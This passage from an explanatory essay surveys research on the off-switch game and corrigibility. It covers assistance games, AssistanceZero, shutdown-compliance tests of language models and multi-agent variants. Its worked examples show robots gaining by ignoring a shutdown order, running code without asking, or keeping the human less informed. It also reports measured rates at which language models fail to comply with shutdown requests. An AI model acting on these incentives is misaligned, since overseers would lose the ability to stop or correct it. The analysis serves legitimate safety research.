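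The philosopher David Thorstad is less worried. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that an urgent request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and that an AI that cares even moderately about people's preferences should take that evidence seriously. He thinks an AI that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after they have emphatically warned it. He compares the first kind to his dog, which doesn't always obey, "but he will not eat me". This is a good reply if the AI's model allows that its plan could be catastrophic. It doesn't apply to Carey's faulty robot, which learns from every order it receives but can't learn that the risky plan is bad, because its model rules that out.

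Designers therefore still have to specify correctly how a robot should learn human values, even if the robot is uncertain about them at first. If they get this right, they don't need the robot to defer, but a mistake won't make it defer once it has learned everything it can. Uncertainty may still be useful earlier, when the robot has a lot to learn and can't bypass the switch.

### Do trained systems meet the premise?

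The robot in the off-switch game has an explicit prior over what the human wants, and its only aim is her benefit. Engineers build today's language models differently, by training a neural network on examples and adjusting it until its outputs score well. Many different programs could produce the same outputs on those examples. Some might track what people want and how uncertain that is, while others might have learned habits that happened to score well. The scores alone don't show which kind training has produced.

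Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to give such a system a conditional goal, such as making staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning in particular, and that future systems may combine it with methods that are easier to program. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said designing today's systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction. Current methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough for a system advanced enough to pose that threat.

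Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant this way in *AssistanceZero*. It helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The player can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant can't. Both gain a point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games.

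A standard training method failed because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In the off-switch game, the robot and the human share the same payoff, so the robot has no such motive.

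AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of the network predicts the finished house, and another predicts the player's next move. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does. In simulations, it built about a quarter of the house, and the simulated player needed 179 actions instead of 245. Human players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player removed a misplaced block, the assistant often removed other blocks with the same fault.

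The assistant also needs a model of how people play. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one close to the noisily rational human of Theorem 2, but it predicted real players poorly. It finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25 percent. The best assistants used a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

The experiment shows that an assistant can act usefully while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals the user has. It doesn't test Carey's problem, since the goal is always a house made of blocks that the assistant can represent, and there is no off switch. For future work on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's task is hidden from the assistant and a second language model judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then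 aim to satisfy the second model's judgment, which could also be wrong.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report one of the newest shutdown tests. The seven language models they tested failed to comply with between 0.8 and 3.6 percent of verifiable shutdown requests, depending on the setting, and the highest failure rate for any one model was 11.7 percent. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model defers for Robbie's reason, because training can teach it to stop on request without making it uncertain about what people want.

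## When the human knows less, questions cost something, or the game repeats

In the original off-switch game, Harriet knows what Robbie's proposal is worth to her, Robbie can ask her without penalty, and the game ends once she answers. Later versions drop these assumptions one at a time.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), including Russell, dropped the first assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version, neither player necessarily knows the full state of the world. Each makes a private observation, and the robot then acts, defers or switches off as before. Both still receive the same payoff, and the human is still rational, meaning she makes the best choice she can given what she has seen.

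### Running the code without asking

Suppose Harriet wants to delete some files, and Robbie writes code to do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only Robbie knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

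| Harriet's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If Robbie always defers, Harriet has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the average value is −1, so she switches Robbie off. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she lets it go ahead. Always deferring is therefore worth 1.

Robbie does better by running legacy code without asking and deferring only on modern code. On average, legacy code is worth 1, because Robbie runs it on both systems, and modern code is worth 2.5, because Harriet allows it on 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. The average of the two is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues prove no other pair of strategies does better.

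Robbie doesn't know whether the legacy code will help or do harm, and Harriet is rational. In the original game, these two conditions would make deferring at least as good as acting. They aren't enough here, because a rational Harriet can still turn down good code that she can't identify.

Harriet can also learn from Robbie's decision to defer. If she knows that Robbie runs legacy code without asking, she can infer from a question that the code is modern. She learns nothing from the question if Robbie always asks.

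If Robbie could tell her which code it had written, she would approve exactly the two good combinations. Always deferring would then be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than any strategy without messages. This is an instance of a general result about redundant observations, which add no information about the state beyond what the other player's observation reveals. Robbie can always defer without lowering the payoff if its own observation is redundant, and never needs to defer if Harriet's is. The original game is an example of the first case, since Harriet knows U and Robbie has no further information about it.

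### How informing the human can reduce deference

One might expect Robbie to defer more as Harriet learns more. A variant of the example shows that this can fail. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system, and two equally likely types of code:

| Harriet's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose Harriet can see only the first digit of the version number. Robbie's best strategy is then to defer on both types of code. She approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an expected value of 1.

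If Harriet can see the full number, always deferring is worth 7/6, but Robbie can get 4/3 by running code A without asking and deferring only on code B. Harriet then knows that any question is about code B, so she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. This avoids only the crash worth −5, which they couldn't single out before because she couldn't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Her extra knowledge therefore raises the payoff and makes Robbie defer less.

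Garber and colleagues also found cases in which a robot defers less after losing some of its own information. The longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes games with limited communication in which giving the robot one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. In all these cases, better information or more messages never lower the expected payoff if both players use the best pair of strategies.

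That condition is demanding because finding the best pair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The researchers therefore also studied a simpler human who draws no conclusions from being asked. Robbie's deference still changes in the same odd ways. Giving this human more information can also lower the payoff, so a robot working for her benefit could have a reason to keep her less informed.

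### Why deference matters if acting pays more

Robbie's decision to run legacy code is good for Harriet by construction, but Garber and colleagues argue that there may still be reason to object, because the payoff may not capture everything she wants. It may be only the function that best approximates what she acts to maximise, and many such functions can't express complicated preferences.

For example, Harriet may care about being consulted. Robbie runs legacy code without asking half the time, which raises the average payoff by 0.75. If each consultation were worth more than 1.5 to her, she would prefer a robot that always asked.

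This answer is reasonable, but it drops the original premise that U is the action's true value to the human. If the payoff is only an approximation, Robbie's model of her values is wrong, and Carey's objection about misspecification applies. Garber and colleagues leave designers to weigh deference against payoff in each application, and they leave open how often situations like their examples arise outside the model.

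### A hundred bookings instead of one

In a one-round game, Robbie loses nothing by switching off after a refusal, because there is nothing left to do. Suppose instead that it proposes a new hotel every day for 100 days, with each hotel's value to Harriet drawn independently and uniformly between −40 and +60. Harriet can refuse only by ordering a shutdown, and she does so on the first day.

Robbie concludes that the first hotel was bad, but it has learned nothing about the other 99. Each of those is worth 18 if Robbie can ask about it. Switching off is worth 0 and staying on to keep asking is worth 99 × 18 = 1,782, so Robbie ignores the order.

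Obedience would serve Harriet badly here, because one signal has to mean both "not this hotel" and "stop altogether". If every refusal ended Robbie's service for good, she would do better to accept a hotel worth −40 than to lose the other 99 bookings, which would be worth 990 in total on average even if she accepted every one.

Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting Harriet reject the proposal but keep Robbie on. If Harriet is rational and still orders a shutdown, Robbie can infer that nothing it might propose later is worth having, so it no longer gains by staying on.

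The repair works only if Harriet never confuses the two replies. If there is a 1 percent chance that she meant "wait", staying on and asking again is worth about 17.8, compared with 0 for switching off. Staying on carries no risk in this model because an idle robot does no harm, so any chance that a shutdown order is mistaken gives Robbie a reason to disobey it.

Mistakes also become more likely as proposals get longer. Suppose Robbie proposes a twelve-step travel plan with the same prior as the hotel, and that a bad plan contains exactly one bad step. Harriet judges each step correctly 95 percent of the time and approves the plan only if every step looks right. She will then approve 54 percent of the good plans. Deferring has an expected value of about 9.5, and carrying out the plan without asking has an expected value of 10, so Robbie does better not to ask. If Robbie asked about one step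 at a time, each answer would be more reliable, but Harriet would have to answer twelve questions.

### The price of a question

In the original hotel example, deferring is worth 18 and booking at once is worth 10. If answering a question takes time and attention worth c to Harriet, deferring is worth 18 − c, so Robbie asks only if c is less than 8. In general, it asks only if c is less than the incentive to defer, Δ. If c is 1 for each of the twelve questions about the travel plan, the total is 12, which is more than even perfect answers would be worth.

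Benavoli and colleagues proved that if messages have any positive cost, however small, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. They advise people who value having an off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. But if questions take up Harriet's time, a robot that isn't penalised for asking will waste it.

These failures are arguably mild. The robot that ignores a shutdown order on day one stays idle or proposes something else, rather than booking the hotel Harriet refused. A robot that skips a question because asking is a burden may still stop when she tells it to, and few people would want an assistant that asked permission before washing each plate. On this view, corrigibility is a matter of degree, and the main concern is whether a robot's departures from it could lead to catastrophe.

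That argument is convincing only if the robot's uncertainty is accurate. A robot like Carey's, which wrongly rules out a disaster, won't accept a penalty to ask about it, and it may go ahead after a refusal if it can explain the refusal as a mistake.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) combines repeated rounds with a penalty for asking. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. She can intervene only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. The AI learns when to ask, but its underlying behaviour stays fixed.

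Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human can't be worse off as a result. One condition is that the game has a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The proof also requires asking to be a burden, because the human's payoff can contain a part that depends only on the AI's strategy. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications that a designer should meet by setting costs and penalties, so the theorem doesn't show that an existing AI's interests match its user's.

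One simulation started with a program that took a short route through a grid, and then added lava to the route. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and chose random moves that avoided the lava. The program learned to ask, and the human to oversee, only near the lava, and the program reached its goal without touching it. A second test used language models with 30 billion parameters in both roles, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations, but because a model played the human, the test doesn't show how well people would learn that role.

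### Options the human can't rank

The original game measures everything Harriet cares about on a single scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) replaces this premise. It describes the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends the other a message. Here the message is a record of the human's choices, which the robot uses to learn what she wants. Because the two share a payoff, the human generally has no reason to mislead the robot.

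Suppose one hotel scores 8 for comfort and 2 for price, and another scores 3 for comfort and 6 for price. If Harriet weights comfort and price equally, the first hotel wins by 5 to 4.5. If she gives comfort a weight of 0.4, the second wins by 4.8 to 4.4. She may have no settled weight, in which case she can't rank the hotels. If somebody makes her choose, she may pick the first hotel on Monday and the second on Tuesday.

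She then looks to Robbie like someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, under their model of how such choices vary, a rational person forced to rank these options looks just like a noisy one. A robot without uncertainty would therefore never defer to her. Developers often train language models on forced choices between two answers, a procedure that Benavoli and colleagues call "flawed from the start".

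They address this by letting her say that she can't rank the options, and by having the robot learn several utilities instead of one. Deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no other move is better by the standard they use to compare several utilities at once. This is weaker than the original result because acting without asking may also be undominated, and the theorem doesn't determine which of two unranked moves the robot should make. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot would remain undecided and take no action.

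### Putting the switch before the task

In the same paper, Benavoli and colleagues add an explicit shutdown instruction and require that the robot neither block an ordered shutdown nor cause an unwanted one. They also require the value of obeying to be independent of the task. They prove that a single utility function can meet all three requirements only if the value of shutting down depends on whether the human has ordered it.

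A designer could give the robot a bonus for obeying, but no finite bonus is always enough, because the number of tasks has no limit. A bonus of 100 outweighs one hotel worth 60, but not two hotels worth 120 together. An infinite bonus would make every difference between tasks negligible, so the robot couldn't choose between them.

They solve this with lexical priority, meaning the robot compares two options by obedience first and considers the task only if they tie. It will then obey a shutdown order however many hotels are at stake, and it can still tell a good hotel from a bad one. The proof assumes that the human's mistakes affect only her judgement of tasks, not her shutdown orders.

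Strict priority would cause trouble with vaguer rules. If "do not kill" always came first, a robot might refuse to drive anywhere, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to manage because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, goes further and replaces the shared payoff with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward the robot for:

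- deferring to the human
- keeping the switch working
- telling the truth
- avoiding irreversible effects
- doing the task well.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower scores can make up for failing to defer. For instance, suppose the task is worth between −60 and +60, and the weights are 251, 140, 130, 121 and 1. Deferring instead of acting gains 502. The robot could lose at most 260 + 121 + 120 = 501 on truth, irreversible effects and the task together, so it defers.

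Nayebi proved that in a single round such a robot always defers, whatever each player knows and however often the human errs. It would defer even in the file-deletion example. Nayebi's version of the game lets the robot send messages, so it could tell Harriet which code it had written and get the full payoff of 2.

The first score directly rewards waiting, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Uncertainty about human values plays no part in it. The robot would also wait for the toddler in the self-driving car to decide, and Nayebi proved that a corrigible robot can be harmful on average if the human approves bad actions. To guarantee that the robot does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes that the human switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average.

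Nayebi also extends the guarantee to many rounds, to robots that build other robots, and to scores that the robot has learned imperfectly. The definitions imply that the conditions for this theorem can hold only if each round counts for less than a ninth as much as the one before. One factor in the bound on the probability of failure then exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the learned scores would have to be almost perfect. The single-round theorem supports the design much more strongly.

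Nayebi proved that if an attacker can rewrite the robot, no program can determine, for every possible robot and environment, whether the robot will ever violate these rules. It is feasible, however, to check for violations within a limited number of steps.

### When there is more than one robot

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, replace the single robot with several. They first sharpen the original result for a noisily rational human. If the robot's prior is normal, it defers exactly when

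|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its prior, and β measures how error-prone she is. With σ and β both equal to 1, the robot defers as long as its expected value for the action is between −0.5 and +0.5.

Suppose Robbie can book a hotel and a second robot can book a flight. If the value of doing both is the sum of the two values, the second robot's choice doesn't affect Robbie's incentive to defer. Agrawal and colleagues proved that in this case, if each robot would defer on its own, both deferring is an equilibrium. If each strictly prefers to defer, it is the only equilibrium without randomised strategies.

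Even a small departure from a simple sum can break this, because Robbie's decision depends on how much its action adds to what the other robot does. Suppose Robbie expects the hotel to be worth 0.4, so it would defer on its own. If booking both brings a discount worth 0.15, and Robbie expects the other robot to book the flight without asking, the hotel adds 0.55 to the total. That is above the limit of 0.5, so Robbie books the hotel without asking too.

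In this example, the failure depends on Harriet making mistakes. If she always chose the best available combination, Robbie could never lose by letting her decide. Rivalry can cause a failure even without such mistakes. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AIs detect a threat to undersea cables. If both AIs wait for human approval, each country gets 6, and if both act without waiting, each gets 3. If only one AI waits, its country gets 2 and the other country gets 4.

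If the other AI is switched off, waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 4, so each AI would defer if it were alone. But if one AI expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both AIs to act, even though both countries would be better off if both waited. This isn't an assistance game, because the two countries don't share a payoff. Making each AI more uncertain about what its own country wants wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to act first.
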